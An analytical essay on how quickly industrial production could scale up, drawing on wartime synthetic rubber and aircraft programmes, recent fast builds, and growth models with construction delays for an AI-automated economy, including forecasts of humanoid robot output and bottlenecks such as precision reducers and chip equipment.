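Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. The United States had made almost no synthetic rubber, although Goodyear had built and tested a synthetic tyre in the 1930s and Germany was already producing a similar material on a large scale. The economist Alexander Field partly blames Jesse Jones, the federal lending chief, for the late start, because he moved slowly on a risk many people had foreseen.

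Individual plants then went up quickly. At Institute, West Virginia, construction began on a former airfield in April 1942, and the first unit for making butadiene, the main ingredient of synthetic rubber, was running less than ten months later, in January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The whole industry took about four years to build, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, a report for Epoch AI. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that output of the main type of rubber rose from 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 by 1945.

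The difference between ten months and four years is largely due to the number of plants that had to work together. The rubber plants needed butadiene and styrene from other plants, and some of the butadiene plants needed alcohol made from grain. The government eventually controlled about 51 plants. Building them competed with ship, aircraft and explosives production for equipment, so the Rubber Survey Committee, which reviewed the programme in 1942, called for it to be guaranteed priority.

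Officials also stopped changing the technology. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* credits this policy with putting the programme on a firm footing in the summer of 1942. Builders could then order equipment without worrying that a better process would make it useless, though they gave up any later improvements. Companies shared patents, which a government can arrange more easily than a private buyer. The whole rubber effort cost as much as the atomic bomb, according to NIST, the federal standards laboratory.

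### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after sudden rises in demand to estimate how quickly robot makers could expand. Their annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 2.0 means output doubles every year. The last column converts the multiplier after the rise in demand into a doubling time.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after, months |
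|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| US and EU artillery shells after 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |

They conclude that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes rubber, where the factor was 4.65, and drones, where it was about 1.2.

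The rubber figure is high mainly because the industry started so small. One new plant can multiply the output of an industry producing a few thousand tons, but it makes little difference to one producing 700,000. The "before" figures also aren't all comparable. American tank output was already growing by 157 percent a year before the date that Denain and Rivière treat as the shock, so the programme had already begun.

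The figure of 32 percent annual growth for drones is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of production that began in small workshops and passed two million a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than eight years. The worldwide count probably includes many drones that companies were already making for other uses, which would hide the growth in Ukraine.

Artillery shell production after Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most relevant case for a country that isn't fully at war. American and European governments wanted far more shells, but they did not shut down car factories to get them. Output grew by 70 percent a year, well below the American wartime rates.

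All of these multipliers include extra output from existing factories as well as output from new ones. A factory that goes from one shift to three can raise output severalfold without a new building. Once all existing factories are running day and night, further growth has to wait for construction.

### Three fast builds since 2019

Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. A widely repeated figure for construction is 168 days. The two figures agree if those are working days, at 21 a month. If they are calendar days, construction took five and a half months, leaving two and a half for fitting out and testing.

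Both counts leave out the second half of 2018, when Tesla reached an agreement with the city and bought the land. Tesla was already making the same car in California, so it had a working design for the car and the production line. The city helped with permits, Chinese banks lent money, and the first cars used many imported parts. Tesla said the plant cost much less per car of annual capacity than its American line, so the speed did not obviously come from extra spending. Denain and Rivière estimate that Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months, which makes Tesla only two to four months faster than a typical Chinese builder, though more than a year faster than most Western ones.

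xAI (now SpaceXAI) says it had its first Colossus computer, in Memphis, running 122 days after starting work in 2024. The computer began with 100,000 AI chips and was housed in an empty appliance factory, so the company did not have to construct a building. The chips and cooling equipment came from manufacturers that were already producing them. Because the grid could not supply enough power in time, the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without an air permit at first, arguing that temporary units did not need one. Civil-rights and environmental groups disputed this and threatened to sue over pollution in nearby neighbourhoods. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the computer started up.

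Germany opened its first floating gas terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, in December 2022, about seven months after construction began. The country needed a new source of gas because Russia had cut its pipeline deliveries. The site was familiar because the energy company Uniper had earlier planned a terminal there but dropped the idea for lack of customers. A special law let officials skip the usual environmental impact assessment. Builders put up a jetty and a short pipeline. The most complex part, the plant that turns liquid gas back into vapour, arrived on a ship the government had chartered.

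Such a ship takes two years or more to build, but this one already existed. Chartering it added nothing to the world's fleet and left one fewer ship for countries that could not match Germany's offer. The expected cost of the government's floating terminals roughly doubled during 2022, to more than €6 billion. Environmental groups objected to the terminal's use of chlorine, which it discharged into the sea.

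The Memphis and Wilhelmshaven projects were fast because somebody else had already built the part that takes longest to build. Other projects can do the same only while there are empty factories, spare turbines and ships for charter, and later projects will have fewer to choose from.

### Why each month saved costs more

Owners can shorten a project by adding shifts, doing tasks in parallel or ordering equipment before the design is finished. The more an owner uses each method, the less extra time it saves. For example, a task that takes 12 months with one shift takes about six with two and four with three. The third shift therefore saves only about two more months, though it needs another set of supervisors and higher pay for night work.

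The earlier an owner orders equipment, the greater the risk. Suppose a $30 million machine has a 20 percent chance of being unusable if the owner orders it three months before the design is finished, and a 50 percent chance at six months. Ordering three months early carries an expected loss of $6 million, or $2 million for each month saved. Ordering six months early raises the expected loss to $15 million, so each of the extra three months adds $3 million.

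Costs also jump when a second chain of tasks becomes critical. Suppose a plant has two parallel chains, one that takes 24 months and costs $2 million per month to shorten, and another that takes 22 months and costs $3 million per month to shorten. The first two months saved cost $2 million each. Each further month costs $5 million because both chains have to be shortened. Once either chain reaches its shortest possible time, spending more can't speed up the build.

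An owner who gains $4 million from each month of earlier opening would pay to open only two months early. A government at war, or a company racing to train an AI model, might value a month at $50 million and pay for every month that can be saved. A very large budget therefore shortens a project about as much as money can, and doubling it again changes little.

Kelley and Walker's untested calculations for DuPont come closest to an empirical estimate. They fit the pattern of rising costs, since saving the first two months added no cost but saving the next two did. Comparing the costs of fast and slow projects doesn't help much, because badly run projects are often both late and expensive, which makes speed look free.

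The aircraft programme started production before designs had settled, which meant extra work on finished planes. The air force sent them to modification centres, which added fuel tanks, guns or radios, so that the assembly lines would not have to stop for every change. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, reports that these centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, equal to about 2 percent of the aircraft industry's peak workforce. The air force's own depots were also modifying 500 planes a month in the summer of 1942.

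Pressure for high output also led manufacturers and the air force to neglect spare parts. By the summer of 1941, the air force was using about a fifth of its new planes for spare parts. An output target that counted only finished planes would not have reflected this loss.

### Can many projects be fast at once?

Projects often become famous because they were built quickly. Suppose a thousand companies each build a large factory, and construction times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow projects, with a mean of 28 months and a standard deviation of 12. The fastest would take about seven months by chance, without a crash programme. The speed of Tesla's plant was not just luck, but record times are weak evidence of how fast a determined builder could expect to be.

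The wartime averages largely avoid this problem, because the air force needed the plants whether or not they were built quickly. The averages probably still leave out the worst failures, such as Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans, which cost more than $23 million and produced two transport planes before the war ended.

The wartime building programmes are also strong evidence that many projects can be built quickly at the same time. The US government sponsored 290 aircraft-related plants. Floor space for airframes, engines and propellers grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, nearly doubling every year. Aircraft output by weight was 45 times higher in 1944 than in 1940, an average increase of about 2.6 times a year. The Liberty shipyards and the rubber industry expanded during the same years, so the speed was not limited to one favoured industry.

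But these industries grew partly by taking resources from others. The government stopped production of passenger cars after January 1942, and by June the car industry had moved two-thirds of its machine tools to war work. Car companies later made more than half of all aircraft engines. Halting car production also released materials, since these companies had used 18 percent of the country's steel and half its rubber in 1939. An expansion of industry as a whole could get a similar one-time gain by converting some consumer production.

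Shortages also moved from one input to another. A lack of machine tools held up production until 1942. The Martin bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. Aluminium was the next major shortage, followed by skilled workers, although new methods let factories use many people with little training. Turnover was so high that manufacturers had to hire 2,100 workers in 1942 for every 1,000 they added to their workforce.

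Managers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943, and one study cited in the official history ranks the time needed to build up management among the main limits on the expansion. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed late deliveries mostly on poor management, while the air force blamed shortages of materials. Both had reasons to shift the blame, since the board's parent agency controlled materials and the air force spoke for the manufacturers. AI systems that could plan and supervise production might have sped things up considerably if the board was right, but would have helped less if the air force was.

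The hurry also led to waste, and by the end of 1943 the country clearly had more munitions factories than it could use. Field finds that overall manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because companies had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products. But aircraft workers became much more productive over the same period, so the famous programmes are a poor guide to the average factory.

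Aircraft plants could also multiply without making their own machine tools, steel or electricity. Other industries supplied these, and could give priority to aircraft as long as aircraft remained a limited part of the economy. If every industry had tried to double each year, the machine-tool makers would have had to double too, using some of their own tools to expand.

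## Growth models that include construction delays

When every industry has to grow at once, growth depends on how quickly existing factories can make the inputs for new ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed for the United States in the online essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He assumes that robots and AI have replaced all human workers but that production methods are otherwise the same as today's. His main estimate, which allows for construction delays, is that output could double every 1.2 years if none of it went to consumers.

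### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. His 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Companion tables record the buildings and machinery that each industry owns.

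Combined, the two sets of tables show how fast an economy could grow if it consumed nothing. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a workshop can build four new machines a year. If the economy has 100 machines, 80 of them can make 800 tonnes of steel a year, which the other 20 turn into 80 new machines. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. If the machines were split evenly between the steelworks and the workshop, there would be only enough steel for 50 new machines a year, and the workshop would be idle three-quarters of the time.

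The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate for any number of products. In this Von Neumann growth rate, all output is reinvested and every industry grows at the same pace. Binder's version of the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the materials and services that the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new buildings and equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate g. Binder solves for the growth rate at which some mix of industries uses exactly what it makes.

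These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.8 a year multiplies output by e^0.8, or 2.2, each year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, which here is 0.69/0.8 years, or a little over ten months.

### Replacing the workers

Binder uses American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries. He counts about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants. To replace workers, he adds an industry that makes robots and another that sells computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works around the clock. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers a server replaces depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which could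 be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Running every plant around the clock, except for maintenance, raises the rate to 0.85. Paying for robots and computing lowers it to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder later writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

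An economy growing this fast would have a different mix of industries from today's. Machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the transition between the two mixes.

The result does not depend much on the choice of country. Binder ran a coarser version for 18 rich countries, with free labour, and excluded Britain and Ireland because their data looked unreliable. The other rates ranged from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that automated industry could reproduce itself about once a year.

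### How a delay slows growth

The effect of delay is easiest to see in an economy with one product and no wear. Suppose each unit of working capital makes g0 new units a year, and each new unit waits τ years before it starts work. The units that start work today were made τ years ago by the smaller stock that existed then. If K is the working stock,

K′(t) = g0 · K(t − τ).

With steady growth at rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(gτ). The growth rate is therefore g = g0 / e^(gτ), or

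g · e^(gτ) = g0.

The table solves this equation for g0 = 0.8, close to Binder's rate before delays, and for capital that is twice as productive.

| Delay in years (τ) | Growth rate when g0 = 0.8 | Doubling time, years | Doubling time when g0 = 1.6, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

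The doubling time can be much shorter than the delay because the economy keeps starting new projects while it waits for earlier ones. With a ten-year delay, each working unit makes eight more before the first of those eight starts work. A slower-growing economy also loses less by waiting, so each additional year of delay reduces growth by less than the one before.

More productive machines help less when delays are long. Doubling their productivity halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by only about a fifth if the delay is ten years. Binder uses the same one-product equation in the third part of the series to explain why delays matter more in a faster economy. The equation simplifies his full model, which includes wear and gives different products different delays.

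### Binder's main estimate

The relevant delay is the effective lag, the average time a unit of capital is tied up before it produces anything. Crews install some materials at the start of a project and others just before it opens, so Binder takes the effective lag to be about half the construction time. His main estimate uses an effective lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which implies that structures take about a year to build. The table adds one assumption at a time, with plants running at emergency rates throughout.

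| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at Binder's prices | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The one-product formula comes close to the full model here. Structures and equipment each make up about half the capital, so the average delay is about 0.29 years. With that delay and g0 = 0.70, the formula also gives 0.59.

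Binder bases the last row on a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. His choices have roughly the same effect as reinvesting half the output. In the later article, Binder says an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, compared with 26 months here. Doubling every 20 months implies a growth rate close to half the 0.79 rate, so the 20-month figure seems to leave out delays and depletion.

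Competition could raise the share of output that countries reinvest. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. The prospect of falling behind might therefore persuade governments to hold down consumption, though their citizens may not accept this for long.

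All the growth rates assume that the economy already has the best mix of industries and that there are no planning mistakes, such as building the wrong factory or leaving one idle for lack of a part. The American war programme fell well short of this.

### Poorer ore and scarcer fuel

Fast growth would use up the best ore. Binder treats this as a rise in the capital needed to produce each tonne of metal. If ore contains half as much copper, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of copper, so it needs about twice as much capital.

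The average grade of mined copper has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent. Most of the 800 million tonnes mined so far is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that mining that much would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to about 0.37 percent and raise capital per tonne by 40 percent. In an economy ten times today's size, that grade would be about 0.15 percent and capital per tonne would be 3.3 times as high. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

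These increases barely affect the growth rate because copper mining uses little of the economy's capital. Multiplying the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines by five lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.78. Manufacturers could also replace some copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. Binder estimates that a transformer wound with aluminium is about 1.3 times as large as a copper one.

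Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Doubling today's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so oil could support about one doubling. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, since solar and nuclear power need more capital. Using costs projected for 2030 and ignoring delays, Binder finds growth rates of 0.45 a year for solar power with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 for nuclear power. He intends his main estimate to cover the switch to renewable power, but it only doubles the capital needed for extraction, which leaves the rate at 0.70. For either solar or nuclear power, the one-product formula with Binder's delays would give a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years,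 or about three years if people consumed half the output.

Even these times are probably too short. Four hours of storage would not keep a solar grid running through the night. A reactor that takes six years to build ties up its capital for about three years on average. At a growth rate of 0.44 a year, that wait multiplies the effective cost of the capital by e^1.32, or 3.7, compared with only 1.2 for the six-month lag in Binder's main estimate.

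### Longer construction times

Binder's one-year construction time is close to the usual time for Chinese factories but less than half the 28 months a large American factory takes. He expects robot crews working around the clock to finish structures in three to six months, which is faster than his main estimate requires. One of his examples is Tesla's Shanghai plant, whose 168-day count is incomplete. Nobody has built a factory with robot crews yet, so the calculation is worth repeating with construction times that builders already achieve.

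The next table uses the one-product formula with g0 = 0.70, the rate after depletion but before delays. The second row assumes that plants take two years to build and that equipment waits six months between delivery and use. The third row adds a steady two-year ramp-up, which counts as one more year of delay for all the capital in the plant.

| Plants | Lag for structures, months | Lag for equipment, months | Doubling time if all output is reinvested, years | Doubling time if half is reinvested, years |
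|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's main estimate | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Two-year construction | 12 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Two-year construction and two-year ramp-up | 24 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The formula is accurate enough here. For the lags in the second row, it gives 0.53 a year, while Binder's full model gives 0.54 before depletion. Ordinary construction times and a slow ramp-up noticeably reduce growth, but industry would still double every two or three years if the other assumptions held.

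Delays would matter more if production methods improved. Binder estimates in the third part that an automated economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year by removing offices and other things that only people need, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and reviving older methods that used more labour and less machinery. If such changes raised the rate before delays to 2 a year, output would double about every six months with the lags in the first row, and every 13 months with those in the third.

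The third part also replaces the two general lags with separate ones for each industry. The result is 0.68 a year before depletion, only slightly higher than the 0.63 for two general lags of similar length. But the separate lags include no time for permits and match the fastest construction yet demonstrated, so the result doesn't show whether slower projects would hold back growth.

They also leave out order backlogs, which Binder calls "queue depth". He counts the three months it takes to make a power transformer, but American buyers have recently waited more than two years for one. Leaving out the queue is reasonable for steady growth, in which transformer factories expand as fast as their customers. A buyer in the queue has usually paid only a deposit, so little capital is tied up. But if a finished factory has to wait for its transformer, all the capital in that factory is idle. This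 is a risk at today's waiting times, so the model is a poor guide to the first few years of an expansion.

### Why mines are different

Using half the construction time works for factories, where the waits are short, and it matches the Census spending figures. It works less well for mines, because exploration and studies take far longer and the cost of waiting rises exponentially with time.

Suppose a mining company spends 5 percent of a mine's capital 12 years before production, mainly on drilling, and the other 95 percent a year and a half before. In an economy growing at 0.5 a year, capital invested elsewhere 12 years earlier would have multiplied by e^6, or about 403, by the time production starts. The early 5 percent therefore costs about 20 times the mine's whole budget (0.05 × 403), and the other 95 percent costs about twice the budget (0.95 × e^0.75).

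The small early expense on exploration ends up costing ten times as much as everything else, and the total is about 22 times the original budget. Estimating the lag as half of a three-year construction period would give 1.5 years and leave out exploration. Using the average wait for all the capital, about two years, would still put the cost at only 2.8 times the budget.

Binder's depletion figures roughly imply that if all mining and all oil and gas production had such long waits, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.4 a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. It would fall no further because spending early reduces growth much less in a slower economy. This case is deliberately harsh, since shale oil takes only two or three years to develop.

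Deposits that companies have already explored would reduce the problem, because an expanding economy would have to pay only for further studies and construction. Binder puts known copper resources at about 2.1 billion tonnes, enough to double the total amount of copper mined so far almost twice, although some of it may never be worth mining. If industry doubled every two years, these resources would last less than four years. Exploration for later mines would have to start almost immediately and take much less than 12 years.

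Exploration could probably take much less time. Much of the historical wait was for finance or better prices, and robots could drill at many deposits at once. But the remaining time would still matter more for mines than for factories, so shortening exploration would be one of the more valuable things an advanced AI system could do in such an economy.

### Chips and other scarce parts

Computer chips may be a bottleneck that Binder's tables miss. Every automated worker needs computing, and the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML could not expand quickly, cheap steel and concrete would not increase the supply of these chips.

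Binder replied to this objection in online comments, posting as djbinder. He argues that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, even with pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy could make up for the industry's long lead times by building more chip-making capacity. He concedes that he had not studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector". He also accepts that computing could greatly slow growth if AI systems needed a thousand times as much as he assumes, though he expects the amount they need to fall quickly.

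His reply is convincing for an economy that is already growing steadily. Suppose the equipment for advanced chips makes up 0.5 percent of all capital and takes five years to expand. At a growth rate of 0.4 a year, the wait multiplies its cost by e^2, or 7.4, making it equivalent to 3.7 percent of today's capital. The economy could support that, but only if it had started expanding chip equipment five years earlier. In a sudden expansion, builders would be limited to whatever capacity companies had already decided to add.

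The same objection applies when an industry average hides a scarce part, such as transformer bushings. Suppose that within a year suppliers can double their output of 99 percent of a product's parts, by value, but can make only 20 percent more of the other 1 percent. The supply of parts almost doubles on average, but manufacturers can finish only 20 percent more products unless they find a substitute for the scarce parts.

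Binder's results suggest that averaging across industries does not generally make growth look too fast. For the United States, with free labour, his calculation gives growth of 0.54 a year with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. He attributes the difference to broad categories mixing industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little. But even 398 categories combine many thousands of products, so this comparison can't rule out a shortage of one particular part. Such a shortage would limit growth for longest if the part has no substitute and its makers need years to add capacity.

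### Work that machines cannot do

The assumption of full automation matters much more than the exact construction time. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest tasks, the "weak links", limit total output. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed in their model of past growth, productivity grows much more slowly, even though the machines doing those tasks keep improving rapidly.

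Binder answers that a few tasks left to humans would not limit production for some time, because the people freed from all other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years, and he expects AI developers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If one task in four still needed humans, production could grow only fourfold, which would take a little over two years.

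This argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. An office worker could not immediately replace an experienced transformer winder, and might live far from the factory.

Even if machines could do all the work, governments and owners might choose not to let them expand this quickly. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. A reader who reposted it wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, because a country that allowed it would become much richer than those that did not. His growth calculation offers little evidence for or against this political forecast.

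## Forecasts of the first years of a rapid expansion

The doubling times in Binder's main estimate apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods and has no backlog of orders. An agent that began expanding today would start with few robots, factories built mostly to serve consumers, and suppliers that have already sold years of future output. Forecasts for the following years range from a tenfold rise in physical output before robots take over to a gain of a few percent by 2040.

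### Changing the mix of industries

The most detailed forecast is *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026), which begins with a simple model. Investors put a fraction s of a country's yearly output Y into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. The sector's capital K then follows

K′ = gK + sY.

If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the country's output has doubled when K reaches kY. Starting from zero, that takes

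t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/s).

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, output doubles in 4.5 years if 13 percent of it is invested, about the share the United States now puts into physical capital, and in 12.5 years if 0.1 percent is invested. (Binder's figures are about five and twelve years.) Cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the doubling time because the automated sector soon funds most of its own growth.

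The full model covers 71 American industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level. In it, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to grow because they are already large and need a lot of capital. The table shows when output doubles if every plant runs around the clock.

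| Share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | First doubling, years | Second doubling, years after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

Binder's forecast that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two roughly follows the second row, which assumes faster construction than most builders achieve. If new buildings took a year to start producing and new equipment took six months, the average delay would be about nine months and the first doubling would take about five years. A two-year ramp-up counts as one more year of delay, which would bring the average delay to 21 months and the doubling time to about eight years, if the pattern in the table continues that far.

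These forecasts count from when AI and robots can do all the work. The expansion could take longer if investors are slow to redirect their money at first, or less time if companies have already shifted towards automation and machinery by then. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers during the boom, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper, and factories might hire more people.

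### More output from today's workers

AI systems could also raise output before robots are ready, by directing human workers through phones and headsets. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, which gives 12, and then round down. They give no date but think the gain could in principle come quite quickly.

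A tenfold increase looks too high for the first few years. The factors may overlap, since well-run firms also tend to have good workers. Top firms may also have better equipment, which advice can't supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) uses American data in which plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could replace, such as management and worker education, so bringing average plants up to the 90th percentile in those areas would raise their output per unit of input by perhaps 15 percent. Better instructions for workers also can't make a smelter that already runs day and night produce ten times as much metal.

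For the next stage, in which robots build robots, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year. One method compares the value of American manufacturing capital with its annual output. The capital is worth about twice as much, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they expect night shifts and better management to shorten that. The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, or longer if the cost of building new factories quickly is included. Their appendix ends with a more cautious range of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

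### Robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière make a narrower forecast, which assumes that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and that human engineers, managers and workers carry out the expansion. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and would be making about 200,000 a year by the time demand jumps. They would then spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

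The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A typical humanoid uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either type would limit output to 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry bought any. Suppliers' current plans would raise reducer output about fourfold by 2030, enough for 2 million robots a year. Meeting the higher robot forecasts would require a 10- to 30-fold increase.

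Factory space is a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 construction workers to build them and up to 120,000 operators to run them. In the West, where a new plant takes two years or more to build, companies could convert car factories instead. Ford switched a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

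These numbers are low compared with Binder's model, which has more than 20 million robots in use around the fourth year. If production doubled every year and reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030, the world would have about 9 million humanoids a year later. If it reached 10 million a year, the world would have about 29 million. For Binder's forecast to hold, suppliers would therefore have to support roughly the 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière think plausible, rather than the 3 million they think clearly achievable. Their forecast excludes robots that build robots, and including them would narrow the gap in later years.

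### Slower forecasts

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform the world in days, because five things limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold most firmly at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them later. An AI system might, for example, design a faster experiment to replace a slow one. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. The essay concentrates on biology, health and politics and gives no timetable for industry.

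In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory expects AGI to raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to between 17 and 18 percent over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. After three years, capacity would be about 65 percent higher instead of 48 percent. The engineer argues that three things limit the gain: chip factories are already highly automated, a wafer takes months to pass through one, and ASML's suppliers need time to expand. The engineer is fairly confident about these bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess.

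The long wafer cycle is a weak reason for slow growth, because a company with twice as many factories can process twice as many wafers at once. The limited supply of lithography machines is a stronger reason, because each takes seven to nine months to assemble and install, and ASML can't increase production until its suppliers do.

Some economists reach lower figures with a different argument. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links in production. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a preliminary paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth,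 even without automated research. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon machines could do nearly all the work.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* (Binder, 2026) estimates how much work would be left for people. In the industries that a self-expanding economy needs, more than half the tasks either need no physical work or would be unnecessary without human workers. Another 14 percent involve operating machines or inspecting things, and 33 percent require moving around and working with the hands. About 18 percent of this hands-on work is in maintenance and repair jobs, which are the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different. If people kept only those jobs, they would do about 6 percent of all tasks, and output could grow roughly 17-fold before the economy ran out of people to do them.

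That calculation relies on robots doing the other manual work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will become dexterous, because a human hand has some 17,000 touch sensors that robot designers aren't currently trying to copy. Binder replies that factories can mount tools directly on robot arms and redesign tasks so they don't require hands. This argument is more persuasive for new factories than for repairs in old ones, such as fixing a broken pump.

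### What would shorten each stage

Intelligence, labour, money and authority shorten different parts of a project. The entries below are judgements based on the records in earlier sections and the forecasts above.

| Stage | More intelligence | More labour | More money | More authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A lot | Some | Some | Some, by fixing one standard design |
| Permits | Some | Some | Little | A lot |
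| Finance | Little | None | A lot | A lot |
| Equipment queue | Some | Some | A lot for one buyer, little at first for all | A lot for chosen buyers |
| Construction | Some | A lot | Some, at rising cost | Some |
| Curing and testing | Little | None | Little | Some, by skipping tests |
| Ramp-up | Some | Some | Little | Little |

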